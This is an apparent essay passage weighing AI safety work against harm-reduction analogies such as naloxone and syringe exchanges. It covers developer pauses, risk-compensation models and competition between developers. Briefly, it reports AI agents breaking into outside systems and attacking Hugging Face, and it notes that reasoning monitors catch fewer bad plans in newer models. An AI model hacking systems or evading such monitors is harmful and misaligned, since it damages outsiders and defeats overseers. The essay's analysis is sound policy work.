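Amodei did not think a pause was worthwhile in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he thought that another year or two of research on existing models could greatly reduce the risk from later ones. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, which might need government support because some agreements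 between competitors are legally difficult.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

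Others refused. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported on September 29, the day he signed the voluntary accord with six companies.

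The leaders of several companies repeated their appeals on November 30. Amodei asked Congress for powers to block dangerous training runs and releases, and for a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

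*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that these appeals had produced no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The objection has some merit, since audits and evaluators cost money whatever a company's size. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own training before any law required it to.

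Some employees want to go further than their companies. The same article reports that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Their refusal to work might affect a developer's plans, unlike that of one volunteer at a card table.

### Do developers want to leave the race?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that most developers would not slow down even if they could do so together. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he acknowledged in the interview that he is not a neutral party.

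He argues against the idea that AI is a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to go slowly and each company hurries only because the others do. He agrees that if this were true, joining the race would be wrong in the same way that littering is. One person's litter makes little difference, but everyone would be better off if people who think alike all stopped littering.

Karnofsky thinks this reasoning fails because the other companies don't think alike. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. These companies would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier.

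He then considered a stronger case, in which everyone who shares his view of the danger stays away from AI companies. He predicted that progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on it, but that the remaining companies would take up the money and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself but expected the overall effect to be bad, because the people who left would be the ones most concerned about safety.

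His argument changes the inequality. Let *s* be the share of the harm that would really disappear if one developer held back, after its rivals had taken up some of the work. Helping is then better when

*d* > *qs*

The earlier invented figures were 0.3 for *d* and 0.4 for *q*. If rivals would replace three-quarters of whatever the developer gave up, *s* is 0.25 and *qs* is 0.1, which is less than *d*, so the safety workers should stay. Karnofsky argues that *s* is small.

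Events since then only partly support Karnofsky's view. Zuckerberg's and Trump's answers fit his description. But the heads of the biggest developers have now said publicly that they want a slower pace, and more than a thousand employees, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, have described the trap that Karnofsky doubted. If people this senior all withdrew, the effect might be more than slight.

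A company can easily say it would like to slow down, so the statements don't prove that the companies would keep an agreement. They do make it harder to claim that nobody would want one. Karnofsky himself thinks AI cannot become really safe without government policy that gets everyone out of the race and makes them follow the same rules.

He also has evidence that pressure can change a company's conduct. Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast food companies to sell only eggs from cage-free hens. Many companies soon promised to do so, sometimes after only a few protesters showed up, and he estimated that they had kept about half or more of the promises. He thinks the campaigns worked because the change was cheap. This suggests that developers may be easy to persuade to take inexpensive precautions, but much harder to persuade to do anything that could lose them the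 lead.

### Can believing it is inevitable help to make it true?

AI developers act on forecasts about one another, whereas a person's decision to inject in Kensington did not depend on a forecast of what other people there would do. One of each company's main reasons for pressing on is its belief that its rivals will, so a widely shared belief that AI development is inevitable can help to bring it about.

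Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers would be willing to wait if it thought there was at least a 70 percent chance that the other three would too. If they all put the chance at 50 percent, none of them waits, but if they all put it at 80 percent, they all wait. The developers want the same things in both cases, and the outcome confirms their pessimism or optimism. Public statements, outside inspection and laws can change the outcome by changing what each developer expects of the others.

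To give developers grounds for such trust, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023) proposed that they test their models for dangerous abilities and all pause when any model failed, so that the developer that reported a problem would not fall behind the others. They would resume once they had adequate precautions. A scheme like this works only if companies can check that the others have stopped, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company.

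In the 1970s, biologists paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and many countries have banned human reproductive cloning. These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because far less money depended on those experiments and they offered no comparable military advantage. Signing an agreement also does not guarantee restraint, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons.

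How convincing "it's going to happen anyway" is also depends on who says it. From an engineer like Quinn, it is a reasonable forecast of other people's choices. A chief executive cannot say it about the company's own next training run, which will happen only if the company decides to go ahead. The executive can say only that some other company would build something similar.

Amodei uses the idea of inevitability selectively in defending Anthropic. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and he rejects the picture of a dice roll with fixed odds of disaster. Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that the benefits would be great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would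 stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of these reasons resembles the argument for needle exchange. The other two are reasons to want AI even if everyone could agree to stop, whereas few people at Prevention Point would have defended heroin for its benefits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Someone who would refuse such a pause thinks developing AI is worth the risks even if everyone could be stopped from doing it. Thezvi also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it could not build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

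### What one company's restraint achieves

The most common reply to this is that a developer acting alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay. After enough such delays, the most cautious developer would no longer be building the most advanced models.

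How bad it would be for a rival to overtake a cautious company depends on how much safer the cautious company is and how its restraint affects everyone else's speed. The reply usually takes both for granted. Anthropic has found its own models breaking into outside systems, so the difference in safety may be smaller than its staff believe. As for speed, Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others towards good practices but also accelerates the field by being ahead. A company that drops back loses some influence over its rivals' safety, but it also puts less pressure on them to speed up.

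Restraint can spread as well. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a race to the top. In a recent example, OpenAI almost immediately matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. thezvi complains that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they still want to protect their trade secrets. As with the hens' eggs, the rival quickly copied a commitment that was fairly easy to make, and both companies became less generous when it became harder to keep.

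Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder test because the company gives up more. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing limits for every company. The delay will have gained more than six weeks if rivals do hold back in the coming months, but if they use the time to catch up, Karnofsky will have been right about *s*, at least for a company acting alone.

In its second, less demanding experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The rule is hard to apply because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. An engineer who uses the new model to make agents more dependable could describe the work as either safety or capability research, and Anthropic would decide which it was.

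### Safeguards for models that will soon be replaced

Even if a developer's decisions were fixed, its technology would still change. A clean syringe made in 1991 would still work today, and when fentanyl replaced heroin in Philadelphia, people needed more syringes but not a new kind. An AI safeguard, by contrast, has to work on a model that the developer will probably replace within months. If a model is in use for six months and a safeguard takes four months to build after its release, the safeguard gives only two months of protection if it fails on the next model.

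The change from one model to the next can be large. The 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time, rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. A person who could once check everything an agent did in a task would now have to review a day and a half of skilled work. If the developer has another AI system do the checking, the safeguard depends on a second model that is also changing.

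Developers also check for bad plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI has reported that this reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. A method that caught most bad plans in an earlier model may therefore catch fewer in Astra, and the developer may not notice because a missed plan triggers no warning.

A safeguard can also get weaker without anyone changing it, because more capable models can find flaws that their predecessors missed. The agents that OpenAI used to test its own defences in September found flaws that its security staff had overlooked, along with one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Anthropic disclosed in November that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers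 enough that they formed an emergency review group.

Suppose the danger from unprotected systems doubles every *T* months, and a safeguard removes a fraction *d* of it and keeps working on every new model. The remaining danger climbs back to its original level after

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *d*))

months. If the danger doubles every six months, a safeguard that removes half of it gains six months, and one that removes 90 percent gains about 20. Nobody has measured how fast the danger really grows, and it need not follow time horizons. Amodei does expect it to grow quickly. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents no worse behaved than those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

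A safety worker could reply that the danger would have been greater without the safeguard, and that is the right comparison for harm reduction. At any given moment, a safeguard that removes half the danger leaves people half as exposed as they would be without it, even if they are worse off than the year before. But this is true only if the safeguard still works and developers would have moved just as fast without it. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the second condition, because the company waited until it had repaired its containment.

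Some safety work remains useful after the model it was made for is replaced. A repaired flaw in the software around a model stays repaired when the developer installs a new model, and a discovery about why models deceive people may apply to several generations. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on his expectation that what researchers learn from today's models will help them with later ones. But a filter tuned to one model's behavior has to be rebuilt repeatedly as the developer releases new models.

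## Does making a system safer lead to more dangerous use?

A safeguard can work as intended and still fail to reduce harm if people respond by taking more risks. The third premise of the harm reduction argument, that help does not increase the activity, assumes this won't happen. But the argument can still hold if use grows, as long as the reduction in harm from each use outweighs the growth.

Economists would express this as an elasticity. Let *h* be the harm per use, and let *e* be the percentage by which total use rises when *h* falls by 1 percent. Total use here means intensity times prevalence in MacCoun and Reuter's identity. If *e* is constant, use is proportional to *h*^(−*e*), and

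total harm is proportional to *h* × *h*^(−*e*) = *h*^(1 − *e*)

The table shows what happens when a safety measure halves the harm per use.

| Elasticity *e* | Use afterwards | Total harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 123% | 62% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% |

The measure reduces total harm as long as *e* is below 1. At 0.3, extra use cancels about a quarter of the benefit, but the measure is still well worth having. At 1, use doubles and total harm stays the same, which some researchers call risk homeostasis. Above 1, total harm rises.

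People respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Suppose a measure cuts the real harm per use by 10 percent, but users believe the harm has halved. With an elasticity of only 0.3, use rises by 23 percent and total harm by 11 percent. Light cigarettes were an extreme case, because the label lowered the perceived harm while the smoke remained about as dangerous as before.

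The formula also assumes the measure protects everyone equally. If the measure halves the harm to users per use but does nothing for bystanders, then at an elasticity of 0.3 total harm to users falls by 38 percent while total harm to bystanders rises by 23 percent.

### Cars

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel most or all of the benefit. This response, called risk compensation, is still often known as the Peltzman effect. But according to the Institute of Medicine, later studies contradicted him. They generally found that deaths and injuries fall even though drivers of safer cars do speed more.

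One of those studies, by Chirinko and Harper in 1993, estimated that air bags reduced deaths by between 13.8 and 26.1 percent. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside them died. Peltzman had found the same shift. This would be expected if drivers with air bags took more risks, because air bags don't protect the people a car hits. Total deaths still fell, so cars pass the test for harm reduction, although some of the people harmed by the change did not benefit from it.

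How much drivers compensate seems to depend on the kind of safety measure. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, whom the Institute of Medicine quotes, expected drivers with better brakes or handling to go faster, follow more closely and corner harder. He found no measurable response to changes that drivers hardly notice, or to changes that matter only once a crash has happened. Air bags don't fit that last finding well, since they do nothing until a crash, yet deaths outside the car rose. His expectation about brakes and handling is more persuasive, because drivers can use better brakes to arrive sooner, while a stronger guard rail gives them no such benefit.

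Evidence from other fields is similar. None of the 11 studies in a review of sex education found a significant increase in how often students had sex. Programs that gave out condoms in schools did not lead to more sex either, but most of them had little effect on condom use, so there may have been little extra safety to compensate for.

The Stanford economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, warns that such results don't show that compensation never happens. Drivers would obviously take more care if their cars had no seat belts and had a metal spike on the steering wheel pointing at their chests. Compensation can also be slow, because drivers need time to notice that crashes hurt fewer of their friends, and legislators may take years to raise a speed limit. A study that compares deaths just before and just after a change could miss much of it.

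### Naloxone

The drug naloxone quickly reverses an opioid overdose. If a friend has some on hand, an overdose is less likely to be fatal, so in theory people might take larger doses or use opioids more often. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking more risks because someone else will cover the loss.

*The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) tested whether making naloxone easier to get led to riskier opioid use. States changed their laws at different times, so the study could compare states that had acted with those that had not yet. It found more opioid-related emergency room visits and theft, and no measurable net reduction in deaths. If riskier use were the reason, it would have offset roughly all of naloxone's life-saving effect.

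Four years earlier, their working paper had put the increase in emergency visits at 15 percent. Mother Jones' *A New Study Says Naloxone Might Cause More Opioid Deaths. I'm Skeptical* (2018) disputed that figure because the underlying numbers varied so much from month to month. Emergency visits could also rise simply because naloxone is saving lives, even if nobody takes more opioids, since a person it revives may go to hospital while a person who dies at home does not.

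In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) tried to reproduce the findings and reported serious faults. The dates of some laws were wrong, he could not verify the source of the Google search data, and the statistical tests were invalid. According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, the hospital records also lacked some quarters of data for 15 states and did not include West Virginia or Pennsylvania, two of the states hit hardest by overdoses. After correcting these problems and using a stronger design, Alexeev found that the laws had no effect on opioid emergency admissions, a result he called "a very precise zero".

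Alexeev's result removes the best evidence that naloxone laws led to riskier drug use. His corrected estimate is for emergency admissions, so it does not by itself prove that the laws reduced deaths.

Studies that follow individual drug users test the idea more directly. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) used repeated interviews in Melbourne to compare how often 189 people injected drugs before and after they learned to use naloxone and received a supply. After adjustment for changes in income, housing, treatment and other circumstances, injecting fell by 9 percent (95 percent confidence interval from a 31 percent fall to a 20 percent rise). Participants were also no more likely afterward to use drugs alone, which is especially dangerous because nobody is there to give them naloxone.

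The interval allows for some compensation, with injecting rising by as much as 20 percent. Even with that increase, naloxone would have needed to cut the risk of death per injection by only 17 percent to keep deaths from rising. The study is also limited because it relied on what people remembered and counted only the first interview after training. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, reviewed five earlier studies, with similar results. According to Colledge-Frisby and colleagues, none of the five found an increase in heroin use and some found modest decreases, though few adjusted for other differences.

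One reason for the weak response may be that naloxone is very unpleasant. It puts an opioid user into sudden withdrawal, with vomiting and pain throughout the body. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a small interview study, people who had been through this said they would go to great lengths to avoid it. All the participants denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, though some suspected that other people might. They had a reason to describe themselves as careful, but the explanation is plausible, because naloxone makes an overdose less deadly without making it attractive.

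Naloxone clearly works. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of programs that supply naloxone to people who use drugs, and found that 98.3 percent of those who received it in an overdose survived. This figure overstates how many lives the drug saved, because some people would have survived without it and many programs learned the outcome only if a participant came back. But opioid use would have to rise a lot to cancel the benefit of a drug this effective, and studies of drug users have found no such rise.

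### Syringe exchanges

The best evidence that syringe exchanges might increase drug use comes from *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022), by the economist Analisa Packham. She identified 86 exchanges that opened in 79 American counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared changes in HIV diagnoses and drug deaths in those counties with changes in counties without an exchange. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the exchanges had not opened.

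Packham found that opening syringe programs reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2 percent, although some of her estimates were imprecise. Public data omitted the number of diagnoses in about three-quarters of county-years because the counts were so small, so she had to ask states for them. But she also found that opioid deaths rose by two or three per county per year, mostly in rural and poor counties and after fentanyl had begun to spread. Siegel's hostile review, *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?* (2022), gives her headline estimate as a 21.6 percent increase.

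She suggests three ways an exchange could increase drug use. Free supplies make injecting cheaper, clients meet other users and perhaps find new sources of drugs, and people may take an exchange as a sign that the local police will be lenient. All three are possible, but her data don't include how often anyone injected. She infers greater use from the deaths and some evidence of more drug-related hospital visits.

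Communities may also open exchanges because their drug problem is getting worse. Stacey McKenna, who reviewed the paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that fentanyl reached different places at different times. If local health workers expected it and pushed for an exchange, deaths would rise after the exchange opened even if it had no effect. She notes that deaths jumped in the first year and fell substantially a year or two later. That pattern fits a sudden change in the drug supply at least as well as a gradual increase in the number of users.

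McKenna also thinks the sample may be biased. Packham could not see most exchanges that opened and then closed before 2017, so the ones she studied may be in places where the need was greatest. Some may also have operated illegally for years before their official opening. These objections don't prove that exchanges had no effect on overdoses. Packham controlled for several differences between counties and found similar results with other comparison groups. But counties that open exchanges probably already have different trends from those that don't, and the study cannot fully correct for this.

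Packham's finding, if correct, means that a clean syringe reduces the danger of HIV but not the danger of overdose. It does not mean that riskier behavior offset most of the protection against HIV. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injecting causes 10 deaths a year from HIV and 40 from overdose. An exchange halves the HIV risk per injection, and people inject 20 percent more. HIV deaths fall to 6, but overdose deaths rise to 48, so the total rises from 50 to 54. If the exchange also gives out naloxone, and this cuts the risk of a fatal overdose per injection by a fifth, overdose deaths fall to about 38 and the total to about 44.

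Over half of American syringe exchanges supply naloxone. Packham didn't know which programs in her sample did, so her estimate is an average over programs that may have had very different effects.

These studies suggest that compensation among drug users is small. No credible study has found that it comes close to cancelling the protection that naloxone or clean syringes provide. In the Melbourne study, even an increase at the top of the interval would be an elasticity of only about 0.26 if naloxone halved the risk of death per injection. The response is probably weak because people with an addiction have strong reasons to inject that have little to do with the exact level of risk. The evidence is much better for people who already use drugs than for people who might start, because a study that follows existing users cannot count new ones.

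### A developer who chooses how far to go

After a safety improvement, an AI developer is likely to increase its risk-taking more than a drug user does. It has staff who measure danger, it follows written rules for acting on the results, and it gains a great deal if it can safely build or release a more powerful system.

Trammell set out a simple mathematical model of such a developer. Other people first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then picks *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. A higher *C* brings more benefit but also more danger, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

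survival = exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718... raised to the power *x*. With no dangerous AI, *C* is zero and survival is certain. At any given *C* above zero, more safety work makes survival more likely.

The developer values catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*. The constant *k* measures how much better it thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. A developer with a large *k* has a lot to lose, while one with a *k* of zero thinks that a world without advanced AI would be no better than disaster. The developer picks the *C* that maximises

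(*C* + *k*) × exp(−*C*/*S*)

Raising *C* a little increases the first factor by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and reduces the second by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops when the two are equal, which gives

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is below *k*, the danger is not worth it and the developer builds nothing dangerous. Otherwise the chance of survival is exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). When *k* is positive, this chance falls as *S* rises, so in the model every extra unit of safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

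The table shows this calculation for *k* = 1. The last two columns add a limit of 3 on *C*, which is explained below.

| Safety work *S* | *C*, no limit | Survival | *C*, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Safety work here makes each unit of capability less dangerous, which leads the developer to build more. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the danger per unit halves and the developer triples *C* from 1 to 3. If it had kept *C* at 1, the chance of survival would have been 0.78. In the elasticity condition, the harm per unit of capability is 1/*S*, and *e* is *S*/(*S* − *k*), which is 2 when *S* is 2 and about 1.3 when *S* is 4. It is always above 1 if *k* is positive. If *k* is zero, *e* is exactly 1 and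 survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does.

The developer has good reason to accept the extra danger, because it values the extra benefit more. Its expected payoff rises from 1.02 to 1.89 as *S* goes from 1.25 to 4. But safety work that makes the developer better off can make someone else worse off. A person who gets a tenth of the developer's benefit from *C*, but would lose just as much in a catastrophe, has an expected payoff of 1 when *S* is 1 and only 0.61 when *S* is 4.

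A developer that overestimates its safeguards does even more damage. If it believes they are twice as good as they are, it sets *C* to 2*S* − *k*. With *S* at 4 and *k* at 1, that raises *C* from 3 to 7 and lowers survival from 0.47 to 0.17. A commenter on Trammell's post concluded that researchers should tell people when a safety measure has achieved less than it seems.

### The limit on capability

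The result depends heavily on the assumption that more capability always brings more benefit, which Trammell himself considers unrealistic. Even if there is no danger, a developer at any given time reaches a point where building and selling more would add more cost than value. The limit of 3 in the table represents that point.

Once the developer reaches the limit, *C* stays at 3, so nothing offsets further safety work, and survival rises from 0.47 to 0.83 as *S* goes from 4 to 16. A graph of survival against safety work is therefore U-shaped. A little safety work makes the activity attractive enough to begin, more encourages people to go further, and beyond the limit it only makes them safer.

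Making aeroplanes safer at first led to more crashes, because it made them safe enough for many people to use. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and hardly anyone would die in a crash. Later safety work greatly reduced the danger of each flight, and pilots had little reason to offset this by flying recklessly, which would save passengers only a few minutes.

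Trammell applies the same reasoning to heroin. Far fewer people use it than drink alcohol, and he thinks the main reason is that it is so dangerous. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually be more popular and kill more people than alcohol does now. This is a guess about a far larger change than researchers have studied, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence on naloxone and syringes. Drug use may increase little when people get clean needles but still increase a lot if the drug itself becomes much safer.

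New technology can also raise the limit. If it rises from 3 to 10, the lowest point of the U in the example comes when *S* is 11 instead of 4, and *S* has to reach about 53 before survival returns to 0.83. Trammell expects AI to raise the limit, since later systems may offer enormous benefits along with enormous risks.

It also matters that, in the model, the developer sees all the safety work before choosing *C*. If outsiders added safeguards after that choice, the developer couldn't compensate for them, and the work would plainly help. In reality, developers can respond but take time to do so, and people are safer in the meantime. A developer may also respond by doing less safety work of its own, which economists call crowding out. Trammell omits this to keep the model simple.

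Trammell also chose the shape of the survival curve for convenience. He says his results hold if survival is *S*/(*S* + *C*) instead, but this seems to be a mistake. With that curve, once *S* exceeds *k*, the developer's expected payoff keeps rising however large *C* gets, so the developer raises *C* straight from zero to the limit. After that, more safety work helps again. The model is good evidence that compensation can be more than complete for a perfectly rational developer, but its numbers depend on the choice of curve.

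The model also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. *AI Safety* (2024) drops that assumption and compares safety work to chalk for a rock climber. Without chalk she would slip at four feet and walk away, but chalk lets her climb higher before she falls, and that fall may kill her. If failures get worse as AI systems become more powerful, a safety measure that only delays the first serious failure until a system is more powerful would be worse than none.

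That conclusion follows from strong assumptions, including that the climber is certain to fall eventually. If the chalk gives her a good chance of reaching the top, or lets her hold on long enough for someone to fix a rope, she should use it. The comparison is more useful as a warning about safeguards that prevent small failures but not large ones, because developers may then learn about the danger only when it has become serious.

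### A developer at full speed

The main objection to applying Trammell's model to AI came from one of his readers, who argued that developers will compensate for added safety only if there is "meaningful restraint" to begin with. This means that fear of an accident keeps them well below the level of capability they would otherwise choose. The commenter saw no sign of such restraint in 2024 and thought it might never appear. If developers are already advancing as fast as they can, safer systems won't lead them to go faster, so safety work reduces risk without an offsetting increase.

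In the table, such a developer is at the limit of 3 whatever the value of *S*. Doubling *S* from 4 to 8 leaves its conduct unchanged and raises survival from 0.47 to 0.69. Trammell largely agreed about the present, guessing that safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much, but he saw a good chance that this would change.

The harm reduction argument therefore relies twice on the belief that developers will carry on regardless. The belief is the reply to people who want safety workers to refuse, and it also means that safety work cannot lead to more dangerous use. Evidence that developers do hold back, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, weakens both points. Critics face a similar constraint, because they cannot describe AI developers as completely reckless and also complain that safety work makes them less careful.

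The amount of restraint matters as well as its existence. Suppose a developer without a safeguard would wait *w* weeks and then release its system anyway, and would use it for the rest of a period of *T* weeks. With the safeguard it releases at once, and the weekly danger falls by a fraction *d*. If the weekly danger is otherwise constant, the safeguard reduces total danger when

*d* > *w*/*T*

If a safeguard leads a developer to skip a six-week delay, it has to remove at least 12 percent of the danger to reduce the total harm over a year. A good safeguard could easily do that. Compensation is a much bigger problem if the developer would otherwise have waited for years or never built the system.

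A developer's own safety rules can also produce compensation. Suppose a developer will release any system that it believes has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers then find a way to halve the danger at every level of capability, the developer can release a system about twice as dangerous by the old standard and still obey the rule. If it does, the risk returns to 1 percent, so the elasticity is 1 by design. People get a more capable system but no additional safety. The rule is still better than no rule because it prevents the developer from going past 1 percent, but the new technique doesn't improve the chance of survival. The technique would also reduce risk if the developer lowered the permitted risk whenever safety improved.

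The commenter also argued that if developers do become cautious, the greatest danger may come from whichever one most underestimates the risk and presses ahead. The commenter thought safety research that helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are would make this less likely. Trammell agreed and added that tests of dangerous abilities differ from work that makes a system safer, because a test can persuade a developer to do less.

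### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have estimated *e* for an AI developer. In 2024 Trammell knew of no attempt to measure compensation in fields where the danger is a global catastrophe, and he asked readers to tell him of any. He suggested that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. That is reasonable, but he offered no data.

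Estimating the elasticity would require knowing at least the change in danger per use and the change in use that followed. Developers publish some information about the change in use. OpenAI's cut in computing power for Astra-class models in August suggests that a developer responds when it thinks a system is more dangerous. But nobody knows how much the company's estimate of the danger had changed, so the elasticity could be well below 1 or well above it. The tighter security may also have reduced use even if nobody had become more cautious.

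Laboratory experiments can control the danger directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a game in which unsafe development was faster and paid better but carried a private risk, whose maximum size varied between versions. Participants often chose the unsafe option in every version, even when the risk could reach 90 percent. If developers behaved the same way, they would already be close to full speed, so making systems safer could not speed them up much. But the participants, most of them from South Africa or Poland, were playing for themselves in a simplified race, with no company, board or regulator to answer to.

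Measuring the effect in a real company would require records that only developers have. A researcher would want to compare the permissions, computing power and release dates the company had planned before a new safeguard became available with what it did afterwards. The researcher would also need to follow the results long enough to catch a slow response. For example, a safeguard might reduce accidents for six months before the developer decides to let its agents work without human approval.

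## What changes when several developers compete?

A safety measure can change which AI developer is ahead, whereas a drug user who injects more safely gains no advantage over other users. A developer that makes its agents more dependable may win customers from a rival, while one that delays a model for safety may lose them. The fear of falling behind can also change what a developer does with a safety measure.

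### What customers pay for

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied what limits businesses that use AI agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular or pilot use. Core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, was the top priority for 38 percent. Only 17 percent named compliance, and 3 percent named governance.

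Businesses cope with unreliable agents by giving them little freedom. In the survey, 68 percent of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One team had an agent that investigated software failures and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the running system. By the *p*ⁿ formula, an agent has to get 99.9 percent of its steps right to finish ten steps 99 percent of the time. A developer whose model makes fewer mistakes can therefore save its customers a lot of checking. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) also attributes these limits to the models of the time not yet being reliable enough to work alone for long.

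This evidence has some weaknesses. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks. What engineers find difficult also only roughly indicates what their employers will pay for. And the survey ended before the 2026 models came out, so businesses may since have given their agents more freedom.

The demand for reliability also does little to protect outsiders. A business has much more reason to pay for an agent that won't damage its own records than for one that won't break into somebody else's. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correct answers ahead of security, even though 69 percent of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

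Anthropic warned in its October 2026 stock market prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning appears in a section meant to list everything that might go wrong. It suggests that Anthropic expects to lose business after a serious safety failure, but not that customers will pay extra for a safer model.

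Customers seem to respond quickly to how well a model works. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. He attributes the slow growth partly to several models that people disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a developer with a weaker model can lose ground within months.

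### What rivals do with a safety breakthrough

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models how competitors respond when safety becomes cheaper. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Robert Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act on human values and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before, and the group asks why.

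The model starts with a curve that shows the highest performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. Performance here means capability and other qualities that help a developer win, such as speed. The curve slopes downwards because a developer that accepts more risk can build a more powerful system. A breakthrough lifts the whole curve, so the developer could keep its performance the same and become safer, or keep its old level of risk and build something more powerful.

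Competition pushes developers to increase performance. Before a safety breakthrough, each developer stops where a little more performance is no longer worth the added danger. The breakthrough makes that further increase less dangerous, so it becomes worth making. If every developer makes it, none of them gains on the others, but they lose some or all of the extra safety.

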